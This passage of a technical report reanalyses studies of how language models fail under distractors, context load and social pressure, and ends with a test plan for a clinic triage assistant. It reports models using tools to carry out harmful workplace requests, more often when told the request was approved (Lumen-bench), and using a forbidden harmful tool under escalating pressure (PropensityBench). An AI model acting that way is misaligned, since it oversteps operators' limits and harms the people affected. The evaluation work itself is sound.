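The paper reports 11.7, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.7 to 36.6. Both figures use the same 480 responses, but 11.7 comes from a mixed-effects logistic regression, which lets some cases be more changeable than others:

log odds of a change = a + b × (anchoring statement present) + u

Here a is the typical log odds without the statement, u is the adjustment for a particular case, and b is the effect of the statement. The odds ratio within a case is e^b, which is 11.7.

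A simplified example shows why the two figures differ. Suppose all the changes came from 6 of the 30 cases, with changes in 8 of those cases' 48 responses without the statement and 32 of their 48 responses with it. The odds ratio for those six cases would be 10. Adding the 24 cases that never change leaves the number of changes the same but lowers the odds ratio to 4.5. In the study, a change became four times as likely with the statement, not 11.7 times.

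Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, so they did not necessarily follow the friends' suggestions. However, one reviewer described the friends' statements as "false reassurance/alarm", so some may have encouraged more urgent care. A change was not necessarily a mistake either, and only 3 of the 480 edge-case responses fell below the lowest acceptable level. The odds ratio therefore measures how easily recommendations changed, not how often they became unsafe.

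In clear cases that needed care within 48 hours or sooner, under-triage was slightly less common with the statement (13.4%) than without it (17.9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that context can influence borderline decisions more than clear ones. The logistic curve has the same property, since multiplying the odds by 11.7 raises a probability of 30% to 83%, but a probability of 1% only to 11%. *EXCISE* (2026), which added distracting sentences to medical exam questions, found that they most often changed answers on which the model was already undecided between two options.

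However, a case that is clear to physicians may still be borderline for a model. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave two other models the ketoacidosis case without blood tests, in all 16 conditions. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus 4.6 recommended it in all eight conditions without the anchoring statement, but in only one of the eight with it. This effect was much larger than any in the original study, even though the case was clear.

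### Whether the factors combined

The 16 conditions cover every combination of the four factors, so they could in principle reveal an interaction, such as an anchoring statement doing more harm when the patient also lacks transport. Ramaswamy and colleagues did not report a test for interactions. Their eight planned tests examined each factor separately, once in clear cases and once in edge cases.

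The data would have allowed only an imprecise estimate of any interaction between anchoring and the barrier to care. If the two acted independently in the edge cases, the 40 changes would divide into about 3 with neither statement, 5 with the barrier alone, 14 with anchoring alone and 18 with both. With counts this small, and treating the responses as independent, the 95% interval for an interaction would run from about a fifth of the estimate to five times the estimate, so a doubling of the combined effect could easily go undetected.

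The emergencies provide even less information because each combination of the two statements has 16 responses, and half of those come from asthma cases that ChatGPT Health nearly always got wrong anyway.

### The effect of the answer format

OpenAI objected to the study's design. A spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2026) that it "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The study's prompt instead required the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for clarification. Peer reviewers had raised similar concerns about the forced choice and the clinical style of the prompts. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the format because it made answers easy to compare, and listed it as a limitation.

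Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested how much the format mattered. They gave the baseline versions of the 60 cases to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used either the original wording or wording that sounded more like a patient's, and asked the models to answer with either a letter or ordinary prose. Two language models converted the prose answers into letters.

| Wording and answer | Accuracy on all 60 cases | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
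| --- | --- | --- |
| Original, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original, written answer | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient-style, written answer | 78.7% | 50.0% |

Overall accuracy varied by less than six points, but the emergency rate tripled between the first row and the last. Every under-triaged emergency in the last row received a C. In the ketoacidosis case without blood tests, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The judges had to score the main recommendation and ignore its conditions, so they often recorded C. When the models had to answer the same message with one letter, they chose D in all 12 responses.

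Requiring a letter answer therefore reduced measured under-triage in this test. It had the opposite effect in the same group's earlier experiment with a newly written asthma case. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 replies when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely. The group first concluded that natural interaction improves triage, but withdrew that general claim after the larger test. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) likewise found that multiple choice helped some open models and hurt a smaller one.

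Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results do not show that it triages reliably. They also collected a new response for each format, so they cannot fully separate a change in the advice from a change in its scoring. The fairest comparison with their 16.7% is ChatGPT Health's record on the same four baseline prompts, of which it missed one. Part of the disagreement is medical. The original team considered the asthma cases emergencies because the measurements indicated approaching respiratory failure, while the physician who audited the reanalysis did not agree that D was the only defensible answer.

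Ordinary conversations would not necessarily go better either. Ranji's *Analyzing New Research on LLMs and Patient Triage* describes an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which models gave accurate advice on their own, but accuracy dropped sharply when members of the public described the same scenarios to them. People left out details or misunderstood the replies. A fair test would supply the patient's answers to follow-up questions in advance. *CARE-Bench* (2026) partly meets this standard by including cases where the right response is to ask for missing information before choosing a level of care.

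The product has also changed. The January version ran on a small model, recorded in the study log as gpt-5-mini. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians found fewer missed warning signs and fewer failures to ask for context in GPT-5.5 Instant than in older models. In July, OpenAI opened the health features to users across the United States, with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol available to paying users (*Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). Neither announcement includes results on the 60 cases, so it is unclear whether the asthma errors remain.

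A model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for testing. ChatGPT Health's stated confidence averaged 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong, and did not predict accuracy within a given case. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) recorded 23 under-triaged emergencies, and the chatbot's confidence was high in every one.

### Medical tests with more than two levels

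Before the ChatGPT Health study, a 2025 test of 28 models on neurosurgery board questions found that distracting text lowered accuracy by up to 20.4%. This maximum shows that some models were vulnerable, but it is little help in estimating the typical drop or how the drop would grow with more text.

*CLEAR* (2026) comes closer to measuring a degradation curve. It began with medical questions that offered the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, then added the other wrong options one at a time. Accuracy fell at every step. The strongest models, including GPT-5.2, lost a similar amount of accuracy each time, while most others lost more at the first addition and less afterwards.

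Guessing could produce much of that steep early decline. A model that guesses at random scores 50% with two options, 33% with three, 25% with four and 20% with five, so it loses 17, then 8, then 5 points as options are added. A model that knows some answers and guesses the rest would decline in the same pattern, but by less. The smallest models in *CLEAR* scored close to chance even with two options, so their results are probably weak evidence about how distraction works.

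Other experiments vary the strength of the misleading material instead of its amount. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) inserted weak or strong evidence for a wrong diagnosis into 318 cases, matching the two in type and format. Strong evidence lowered final accuracy by up to 26.7 points more than weak evidence. It lowered accuracy even when a case already contained enough information for the right diagnosis.

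The same paper compared prompts that repeated existing evidence with prompts that added irrelevant text. Neither addition contained new diagnostic information, but the next response differed in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons. A study therefore needs a control with a harmless remark of similar length before it can attribute every changed answer to a misleading remark. The ChatGPT Health study only compared responses with and without the anchoring statement, so some of its 32 changes may have come from the presence of an extra sentence rather than its content.

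Single distractors can vary widely in strength. In *EXCISE*, choosing which wrong answer the distractor sentence should favour lowered accuracy by 3.5 to 6.1 points compared with a random choice, and choosing the most effective wording lowered it by a similar amount again. These prompts all contain one distractor, so a graph of accuracy against the number of distractors would not separate them by strength.

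*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) increased the number of old reports placed before a chest X-ray from zero to five. Most concerned other parts of the body, such as a wrist or knee. But the researchers wrote normal reports when the current X-ray was abnormal, and abnormal ones when it was normal. Each extra report added both load and a misleading cue, so a curve from this test cannot show which one caused a decline.

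### What two levels can reveal

Testing with and without one misleading remark gives only two data points, which many curves could fit. The table extrapolates the edge-case result to prompts with two or three remarks under three assumptions. In the first, each remark adds the same number of percentage points. In the second, each remark multiplies the odds by 4.5. In the third, each remark adds a tenth as much as the one before.

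| Remarks | Equal steps | Equal odds ratios | Front-loaded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 23.3% | 41% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 75% | 14.4% |

The study's results fit all three equally well. The odds ratio does not favour the middle column, because with only two levels a logistic formula fits the average perfectly whatever the true shape.

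Testing only two levels of pressure can still narrow down where a plateau in accuracy ends. If adding one remark clearly lowers accuracy, any plateau ended before that remark. If the remark has no effect, the plateau extends at least that far for those cases and that wording. Comparing many cases can also show which ones are fragile, as the difference between edge cases and clear cases did for ChatGPT Health.

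The most abrupt change in the study was in a safety feature of ChatGPT Health, a banner with the number of a crisis line. For one patient with suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 conditions when the prompt contained no measurements and in none when it also included normal test results. Because the second prompt added all the results at once, it is unclear whether the decline was sudden. The banner might have vanished with the first normal value or only after several, or its chance of appearing might have fallen a little with each. For another patient, the banner appeared in all 16 conditions with measurements and only 7 without, so measurements do not suppress it in general. Testing whether the decline was gradual or sudden for the first patient would take prompts with one, two and three of the results, each run several times.

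## Whether combined pressures do more harm than their sum

The property manager's assistant must handle other tenants' leases and a misleading email at once. Many experiments, including CogLoadBench, vary one factor at a time, so they can't show whether two factors together do more harm than their separate effects predict. Testing this requires a factorial experiment, which tries every combination of the factors, and a rule for adding up the separate effects.

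### The sum depends on the scale

Suppose the assistant gives the right notice date 95% of the time when it has only the tenant's own lease. Adding the other leases alone lowers this to 90%, and so does adding the colleague's email alone. If the two five-point losses simply add up, the assistant will be right 85% of the time when it has both.

Adding the losses in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, gives a different answer. The odds of a right answer are 19 to 1 at 95% and 9 to 1 at 90%, so each change multiplies the odds by 9/19, or equivalently subtracts 0.75 from the log-odds. With both changes, the odds are

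19 × (9/19)² = 4.26

which is a probability of 81%.

If the assistant is right 81% of the time with both changes, a researcher working in percentage points finds an interaction of four points, and one working in log-odds finds none. If it is right 85% of the time, the first researcher finds no interaction, and the second finds that the two changes do less harm together than expected. Both researchers are correct, so a report of an interaction means little unless it names the scale.

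Percentage points are useful for decisions that depend on the number of wrong answers. An office that sends 1,000 such requests a month would get 150 wrong dates at 85% accuracy and 190 at 81%, and it has to deal with the extra 40 whichever scale is used. Log-odds are better for comparing settings with different starting accuracy, because a model that is right only 8% of the time can't lose ten points. If the two changes cause failures independently, it makes sense to multiply success rates. Each change then spoils about 5.3% of the answers that would have been right, which predicts 85.3% accuracy for both together.

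The choice of scale matters most near an abrupt breakdown. Suppose a model's accuracy follows a logistic curve with its midpoint at 50 distractors and a slope of 0.2. Thirty distractors lower its accuracy from almost 100% to 98%. Two sets of thirty lower it to 12%, a loss of about 88 points, although the separate losses add up to only about 4. Each set lowers the log-odds by the same amount, so there is no interaction on that scale. Two loads that each seem harmless can therefore cause a large drop together because they use up the same margin.

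Some interactions appear on every scale. One occurs if the email has no effect by itself but changes the result when added to the other leases. Another occurs if a factor does harm alone but helps when a second factor is present.

### Social pressure, language and instructions

*Lumen-bench* (Bonás, Laitz and colleagues, 2026) is a large factorial test of harmful actions. It gave 30 models 108 workplace requests that an assistant should refuse, such as filtering out all female job applicants. Each request was presented in five languages, with either no social pressure or one of five kinds, and under two system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model. The ethical prompt told the model to assess requests carefully and refuse harmful ones, and the neutral one did not. The models had working tools in a simulated office, and the researchers counted how often the models used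 these tools to carry out the request.

One kind of pressure was a claim that someone had already approved the request, and its effect shows how much the scale can matter in real data.

| | Ethical prompt | Neutral prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful actions, no pressure | 2.35% | 12.27% |
| Harmful actions, claimed approval | 3.79% | 15.10% |
| Increase in percentage points | 1.44 | 2.83 |
| Odds ratio | 1.64 | 1.27 |

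The claim of approval raised the rate of harmful actions by about twice as many percentage points under the neutral prompt as under the ethical one, but it increased the odds by a larger factor under the ethical prompt. If the effects of the neutral prompt and the claim are added in percentage points, the expected rate for the two together is 13.7%. If they are added in log-odds, it is 18.6%. The actual rate was 15.1%, so the combination did more harm than expected on the first scale and less on the second. Percentage points are probably the more useful scale for an operator who wants to prevent harmful actions. These rates are averages across models whose own rates ranged from 0% to 46%, so individual models may not follow the same pattern.

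Bonás and colleagues also tested whether pressure had a different effect in other languages than in English. None of the 40 differences was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Under the neutral prompt, however, 18 of the 20 estimates showed a larger effect outside English, by up to 1.8 points. These 18 are weaker evidence than 18 independent estimates would be, because the five estimates for each language use the same no-pressure results, and an unusually low rate in those results would raise all five.

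No request in the test combined two kinds of social pressure, so the test can't show whether a deadline and an order from a superior do more harm together. It also included no distractors.

### Difficulty, length and distractors in CogniLoad

*CogniLoad* (Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues, 2025) varied three kinds of load independently in logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes several people by attributes such as the colour of their socks and the music they last heard. A series of statements then changes these attributes, for example by switching everyone in green socks to electronic music. At the end, the model has to give one attribute of one person.

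The researchers changed three settings:

- Difficulty, from 1 to 10, sets the number of attributes and increases the number of people, possible values and conditions in each statement.
- Length is the number of statements, at 20, 50, 100 or 250.
- The relevant share, from 5% to 95%, is the proportion of statements that affect the person in the question. The others are hard distractors, because they have the same form and change someone else.

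The researchers tested 22 models on all 140 combinations, with 100 puzzles per combination for 13 open-weight models and 10 for the rest. For five models, the table shows accuracy at each length, how many of the longest puzzles failed because the model reached its token limit, and the length at which the researchers' regression predicts 50% accuracy.

| Model | 20 | 50 | 100 | 250 | Hit token limit at 250 | 50% length |
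| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 98% | 96% | 76% | 9% | 383 |
| o3 | 99% | 98% | 94% | 68% | 7% | 357 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 98% | 82% | 21% | 77% | 153 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 97% | 87% | 56% | 27% | 5% | 105 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82% | 55% | 38% | 26% | 0% | 54 |

GPT-5 held up best, still solving 82% of the puzzles at the highest difficulty. The thresholds for GPT-5 and o3 are extrapolations, since no puzzle had more than 250 statements. Kaiser and colleagues call length the dominant source of failure, although the comparison depends on the ranges of length and difficulty they chose. Qwen3-32B lost 56 points between the shortest and longest puzzles and 48 between the easiest and hardest. Longer puzzles also have both more distractors and more changes for the model to follow. If half the statements are relevant, going from 20 to 250 statements raises the number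 of distractors from 10 to 125, and the number of changes rises just as much.

Several declines level off at low accuracy because models can still guess some answers correctly. The number of possible answers grows with difficulty, from 3 to 11, and a model that picked one at random would be right about 19% of the time on average. Qwen3-32B scores 26% on the longest puzzles, which is not far above that.

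### How the token limit created a breakdown

The apparent plateau and steep fall in Gemini 2.5 Pro's results mostly reflect how many tokens the model used for its reasoning. Each model had about 32,000 tokens for the puzzle and its response together. Of Gemini's 350 attempts at the longest puzzles, 268 ran out of tokens and only 10 gave a wrong answer.

Gemini correctly solved 72 of the 82 puzzles it finished (88%), but its score might have been different if it had finished them all. At least 60 of those 82 were at the lowest difficulty, so the puzzles it failed to finish were mostly harder. Measuring its real accuracy curve would require rerunning the unfinished puzzles with a higher limit.

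The limit also makes length and difficulty interact. A longer puzzle uses more of the token budget before the model starts, and a harder one needs more reasoning. GPT-5 hit the limit 32 times, always on puzzles with 250 statements. It did so on 29 of the 70 puzzles of that length at the highest difficulty (41%), compared with about 1% of the others of that length. Someone looking only at accuracy could mistake this for a weakness in reasoning that appears when length and difficulty combine.

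Qwen3-32B's decline was different because the token limit did not cause it. The model almost never hit the limit, and its largest loss came early, between 20 and 50 statements.

### A regression without interactions

Kaiser and colleagues summarised each model's results with a logistic regression:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁d + β₂ log₁₀N + β₃ρ + β₄ρ²

d is difficulty, N is length and ρ is the relevant share. The β values describe how sensitive the model is to each. No term multiplies two of the factors, so the equation assumes that their effects add in log-odds. The design could have tested this assumption, but the researchers left interactions for later work.

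The equation rules out any interaction in log-odds, but it still predicts a large one in percentage points. For GPT-5, with half the statements relevant, it predicts nearly 100% accuracy on the shortest and easiest puzzles. Raising difficulty to 10 lowers accuracy by about 1 point, and raising length to 250 lowers it by about 7. Raising both lowers it by about 72 points, to 28%. A reader who saw only these predictions might conclude that each load makes the other more harmful.

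The squared term lets accuracy be lowest in the middle of the range, and most models did worst when about 25% to 50% of the statements were relevant. GPT-5 scored 97% when 5% of the statements were relevant, 89% in the middle and 91% at the highest share. A plausible reason is that a model has to judge whether each statement applies to the person in the question. When almost none or almost all of the statements apply, a model can do well by assuming the usual answer, but this fails in between. When the relevant share is high, later changes also overwrite many earlier mistakes.

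Because of this U shape, one of the published thresholds means the opposite of its description. Kaiser and colleagues describe the threshold as the smallest relevant share at which a model still reaches 50% accuracy, and they put it at 16% for Phi-4-reasoning-plus. But according to their own equation, this model's accuracy is above 50% when the share is below 16% and drops below 50% once the share rises past 16%.

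The U shape was deeper on difficult puzzles and almost disappeared on long ones, which suggests that the factors interact. Some of this could again come from the accuracy scale, because a weak model that is already close to guessing has little accuracy left to lose.

### Which part of a threatening prompt does the harm

Kumar (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, tested which part of a hostile prompt makes models fail. In each of 291 tasks, a model had to recognise a problem: a question that might have no answer, an ambiguous request, or a draft solution that might contain a mistake. Eleven models tried each task three times under each of six conditions, and one condition was run twice, which gave 67,221 scored replies.

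The full prompt combined a system message that threatened the model, for example with being shut down or replaced, and an instruction at the end of the task to respond in the wrong way. On the multiple-choice questions, the model had to choose a letter and could not refuse or say that the information was insufficient. Kumar also tested the threat without the instruction, and the instruction with a harmless system message.

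| Model | Neither part | Instruction, harmless message | Instruction and threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.3% | 70.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.1% | 66.6% | 57.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.1% | 63.3% | 59.2% |
| Qwen3-80B | 78.6% | 65.8% | 64.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 62.3% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.0% | 57.5% | 67.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.7% | 82.4% | 83.4% |

With both the threat and the instruction, 8 of the 11 models did significantly worse than with neither. The threat alone changed accuracy by less than three points in every model, compared with a neutral prompt. Kumar concludes that the instruction is necessary and sufficient for the collapse, and that the threat is not the main cause.

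The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since no model collapsed without the instruction. But the threat mattered a lot in DeepSeek V4 Pro. It did almost nothing alone, so on every scale, adding it to the instruction should have left accuracy at about 70%, but accuracy fell to 49%. In Gemini 3.1 Pro the interaction went the other way, and accuracy was ten points higher with the threat than with the harmless message. In Qwen3-80B the threat made almost no difference.

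When the parts interact, removing them one at a time can't measure how much of the loss each one caused. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, removing the instruction recovers about 30 points, and replacing the threat with a harmless message recovers 21. These add up to 51 points, although the whole loss was only 30.

The experiment never tested the harmless message without the instruction, so its effect alone is unknown. It may have made Gemini more likely to follow the instruction, in which case the threat did not protect the model. Kumar suggests that the threat triggers a defensive response, but the experiment did not test this. For most models without built-in reasoning, the threat-only condition also added a request to reason in writing, so the threat was not the only change.

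The instruction told DeepSeek V4 Pro to pick a letter, which counted as a failure on questions that had no answer. The model complied, and its accuracy on those questions fell from 100% to 15.7%, while it did as well as before on questions that had an answer. "Collapse" is a misleading word for this drop, because the model was following the instruction and could still recognise an unanswerable question. In this report's terms, the instruction was a strong form of pressure.

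The result still matters in practice, since many companies tell their assistants always to give an answer. If the property manager's software did this, the assistant might invent a notice date for a lease that doesn't contain one, even without a threat or hostile user. Kumar's experiment is good evidence for checking such instructions, but weaker evidence about how widely the effect applies, because each type of task had only one version of the instruction. In Gemma 3 27B, the effect of the instruction with a harmless message would also not meet the stricter significance threshold Kumar applied to the combined prompt. Kumar has published all the records, so others can repeat the analysis.

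The instruction was either present or absent, so the results don't show whether a milder request, such as asking the model to answer where possible, would do a little harm or none.

### The claim that contradictions multiply

Akihito Sunagawa makes a more ambitious claim in *Structural Collapse as Information Loss* (2026). On this account, a shrinking context margin and contradictory constraints multiply each other's effects, and models then fail suddenly. The paper expresses this as a survival formula:

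S = N × (μ/μ_c) × e^(−δ)

S measures how much capacity to solve the problem remains. N is an effective number of possibilities, μ is the context margin, and μ_c is its critical value. The last factor depends on δ, the total information in the constraints, measured in nats. A constraint that leaves a fraction q of the possibilities contributes −ln q nats, so one that rules out half contributes 0.693.

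Part of this is exact for satisfiability problems, which ask whether some choice of true and false values can meet a list of conditions. With n variables there are 2^n possible choices. In the standard version, each condition involves three variables and rules out one of their eight combinations, so a random choice meets it with probability 7/8. With m random conditions, the average number of solutions is

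2^n × (7/8)^m = 2^n × e^(−δ), where δ = m × ln(8/7)

A condition that ties two variables together, for example by requiring them to differ, rules out half the choices. The theory therefore predicts that the number of solutions falls ln 2 / ln(8/7) = 5.19 times as fast with such conditions as with conditions that rule out one eighth of the choices. In Sunagawa's experiments, it fell 5.04 times as fast. A computer has checked the proofs of the mathematical results.

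Even here, the exponential formula doesn't locate the sudden change. It describes a smooth decline in the average number of solutions, which falls below one at 5.19 conditions per variable, but large random problems stop having solutions at about 4.27. With 1,000 variables and 4,500 conditions, the average is about 10^40 because a few problems have an enormous number of solutions, yet nearly every problem has none. The abrupt change is in whether a problem has any solution. Sunagawa uses a further calculation to explain 74% of the gap between the two thresholds.

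The evidence from language models is much less exact. The first version of Sunagawa's abstract reported experiments on three models, and the newer version reports 11. In both versions, two stresses that did not cause failure alone caused it together. One structural contradiction also did more damage than ten factual ones in models that were accurate to begin with. But there is no known way to count the possible answers that a sentence in a prompt rules out, so δ is an estimate for language models, and the formula can't make the precise predictions it makes for satisfiability.

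Sunagawa argues that the combined failures rule out additive models. They do rule out a simple sum of percentage points. Suppose S starts at 100 and the model fails when it drops below 1. Halving the context margin leaves 50, and contradictions worth 4 nats leave 1.8, so the model survives either one. Both together leave 0.9, and it fails. But a model that starts with a reserve of 10 and loses 6 to each stress also survives either one and fails with both, and its losses simply add up. Taking the logarithm of the survival formula turns its multiplication into addition as well:

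ln S = ln N + ln(μ/μ_c) − δ

To tell these accounts apart, researchers would need several levels of each stress, including levels close to the point of failure.

The newer abstract also reports that models with enough initial ability stayed perfectly accurate from 500 to 128,000 tokens when there were no contradictions. According to the abstract, contradictions cause most of the harm usually blamed on length. Liu's results with neutral text and conflicting codes partly support this, but in Gao and colleagues' experiment, easy filler that contradicted nothing still lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy.

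A companion preprint also fits the claim poorly. In *Contradiction Metabolism for LLMs* (2026), a model learned a set of facts and had to recall them after 180 turns of conversation. Its accuracy fell to 57% after ordinary conversation and to 21% when the conversation included contradictory information. The contradictions clearly lowered accuracy, but the model also got 43% of the facts wrong without them. Each condition had only three runs.

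Some of the failures may also be reasonable behaviour. The preprint suggests that capable models treat contradictions as corrections from the user. If a manager first says notice is due in March and later says June, the assistant can't know which is right unless it has the lease. A test of contradictions therefore has to make clear which statement the model should trust.

### Deadlines, shortages and repeated failure

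*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) came closer to tracing how models' behavior changes as pressure rises. It gave models simulated tasks and two tools for completing them. One was safe, and the instructions explicitly forbade the other because it would cause harm. The safe tool always returned an error, so a model could either keep trying it or use the forbidden one.

The model also received messages that pushed it to finish. These messages applied six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, financial stakes and scarce resources, and each kind had a series of twelve messages of increasing intensity. The benchmark contains 979 scenarios, each with all six kinds.

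Use of the forbidden tool rose with pressure in all four models that the researchers examined most closely, though at different rates. o3 used it least and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it most, reaching 79.0% under pressure. Giving the tool a harmless name instead of an alarming one also raised o4-mini's rate from 15.8% to 59.3%, even though the tool's description and the warnings about its consequences stayed the same.

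The rising curves don't show that stronger messages have a stronger effect. A run ends as soon as the model uses the forbidden tool, so a count of all the models that have done so by a given level can only go up. If every message had the same 5% chance of causing misuse, 46% of runs would have ended in misuse after twelve messages. As the messages got stronger, the senders also became more senior and the model had more chances to see the safe tool fail. A cleaner test would begin some runs with the strongest message and repeat the mildest one in others, with the same number of errors in both.

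Each run also used only one kind of pressure, so the benchmark can compare the effects of a deadline with those of a shortage of resources, but it can't show what happens when a model faces both.

### How few tests combine them

Very few experiments cross distractors, social pressure and misleading cues, and none of the four described here contains all three. CogniLoad crosses three kinds of load but has no social pressure. *Lumen-bench* crosses social pressure with language and instructions but has no distractors. The ChatGPT Health study and the experiment on repeated false claims also included combined conditions, but neither varied the number of distractors.

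One likely reason is the amount of testing required. In the example with the notice date, the two scales give 85% and 81%, a difference of four points. Measuring the interaction to within four points either way would take about 920 separate questions in each of the four conditions, whereas measuring the effect of the other leases to the same precision would take about 330 in each of two conditions. Asking the same questions in every condition would reduce these numbers. But a test needs several levels of each factor to show where a breakdown begins, and three factors with four levels each produce 64 conditions.

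## How to test for a breakdown before deployment

Suppose a clinic wants an assistant to read the messages patients send overnight, along with their records, and decide how soon each patient needs care. If the assistant misses an emergency, a patient could die. Before using the assistant, the clinic has to find out how much load and pressure it can take before it starts to miss emergencies, and whether staff would get any warning. All figures for this clinic are invented.

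### What to settle before the first trial

The clinic first counts the old documents that came with each of last year's messages. Half came with six or fewer, 95% came with 40 or fewer, and the most was 90. The clinic also counts how often a relative's opinion appeared and how often patients argued with the advice. The test should go well beyond these ranges as well as cover them, because a breakdown at 100 documents would leave little margin above the 90 already seen.

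The harmful outcome here is the assistant rating an emergency as something less urgent. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of this, because if 2% of messages are emergencies, an assistant that misses all of them can still be 98% accurate.

The correct answer has to stay the same as the clinic adds documents, so physicians have to read the documents first and confirm that none of them changes it. An old letter about heart disease, for example, can't serve as a distractor in a case of new chest pain, because it makes the pain more worrying. Some distractors should be easy, such as vaccination records, and others hard, such as notes on a similar symptom that turned out to have an unrelated cause.

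### One load at many levels

The clinic then runs the same emergencies with 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 added documents and changes nothing else. Doubling the number of documents means that half the tests use eight or fewer, where performance would drop most if the decline were front-loaded, while the largest test still goes far beyond the longest real file.

Testing at only three evenly spaced levels would take less work but could mislead the tester. When Gao and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, its accuracy was 87% with no hard distractors and 62% when all the distractors were hard. With half of them hard, it would probably have been about 65%, judging from the results at 40% and 80%. The last column shows what a tester would predict by drawing straight lines between those three values.

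| Hard share | Measured accuracy | Prediction from 0%, 50% and 100% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 76% | 85% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 83% |
| 20% | 70.5% | 78% |
| 40% | 66% | 69% |
| 80% | 62.5% | 63% |

The tester would know that most of the loss came in the first half, but not that most of that loss came in the first tenth. At a hard share of 10%, the prediction is 10 points too high. A sudden drop at 45% would have given the same three results.

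The clinic repeats this with its other loads and pressures, such as the number of house rules in the prompt and the number of times a patient insists on staying at home. Each misleading remark also needs a harmless remark of similar length as a control.

### Several factors at once

The clinic needs a factorial experiment to find out how the factors combine. *The 2k Fractional Factorial Designs* (Box and Hunter, 1961) describes the classic kind, in which each factor has two versions, low and high. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) used this design to test social pressure. It switched each of four manipulative styles, including personal insults and conditional approval, on or off under two system prompts, and tried all 32 combinations on the same tasks.

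The clinic has six factors: old documents, a second task, a relative's reassurance, an insistent patient, a long list of house rules and a stated deadline. Each has a low and a high version, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations. The clinic can halve this number by keeping only combinations with an even number of high factors. Of these 32, one has no high factors (the easiest), 15 have two, 15 have four and one has all six (the hardest).

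In this half, each factor is high in 16 combinations and low in the other 16, so its main effect is the difference between the average results of the two groups. The 32 results are enough to estimate the overall average, six main effects and 15 pairwise interactions. The remaining ten estimates each mix two three-way interactions.

Leaving out combinations makes some effects impossible to separate. In the combinations that remain, documents and the second task are both low or both high exactly when an even number of the other four factors are high. The interaction between documents and the second task therefore can't be separated from the four-way interaction of the others. Likewise, each main effect can't be separated from the interaction of the other five factors. The estimates are sound only if interactions among four or more factors are negligible.

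That assumption is least safe near an abrupt breakdown. Suppose the assistant catches every emergency unless all six factors are high, when it misses every one. Each factor is high in 16 cells of the half-fraction, and the assistant fails in only one of them, so each factor's estimated main effect is about 6 percentage points. Someone reading only those estimates would see six modest effects and overlook the combination in which the assistant fails completely. The clinic should therefore look at the miss rate in each of the 32 cells as well as the estimated effects.

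With 100 emergencies in each cell, the test takes 3,200 trials. If the assistant misses about 10% overall and the trials are independent, the main effects are accurate to within about 2 percentage points, the pairwise interactions to within about 4, and the rate in a single cell only to within about 6. If some combinations are too contrived to occur, *TCARD* (2026) offers nearly balanced two-level designs that restrict how many components a prompt can contain.

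A two-level design cannot reveal curvature, because a straight line fits any two points. SAS's *Example 7.3 Factorial Design with Center Points* explains that such designs assume a nearly linear response, and recommends checking this with repeated trials at the centre of the design. If the response is linear, accuracy at the centre should equal the average over the corners. Accuracy well above that average suggests a plateau followed by a fall, while accuracy well below it suggests that most of the decline happens early.

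Jones and Nachtsheim (2011) describe adding centre runs as the traditional remedy for the inability of smaller two-level designs to detect curvature. But a centre run sets every factor to its middle level at once, so it cannot show which factor causes the curvature. Some factors also have no middle level, such as a relative's remark, which is either in the prompt or not. The curves for single factors partly make up for these limits.

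Finally, the clinic raises several factors together. It might start with 40 documents, 20 house rules and two insistent messages, then try 1.5, 2 and 3 times as many of each. If the factors use up the same margin, accuracy will fall at a lower level of each than when the clinic raised each one alone.

### Finding where the curve is steep

Testing every load equally wastes trials on flat stretches. A sequential test uses its early results to decide where to look next:

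1. Run 40 emergencies at each of the ten document levels.
2. Find the two neighbouring levels with the largest drop between them.
3. Run 40 more halfway between those levels.
4. Repeat until the gap is small enough for the decision at hand.

Suppose the assistant catches 39 of 40 emergencies with 32 documents and 22 of 40 with 64. In the next two batches of 40, it catches 38 with 48 documents and 30 with 56. Most of the drop therefore seems to occur between 48 and 64 documents. Finding it took 480 trials, while testing in steps of eight from 0 to 256 documents would have taken 1,320.

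If the curve is logistic and falls to zero, the best loads for estimating its midpoint and slope together are those where the assistant succeeds about 82% and 18% of the time. The clinic cares more about where misses begin, so it should also run many trials near the end of the plateau. It should run some trials at loads away from the apparent drop, in case there is another. It also needs to repeat the trials around the drop with new patients, because the largest of nine gaps will be partly due to chance.

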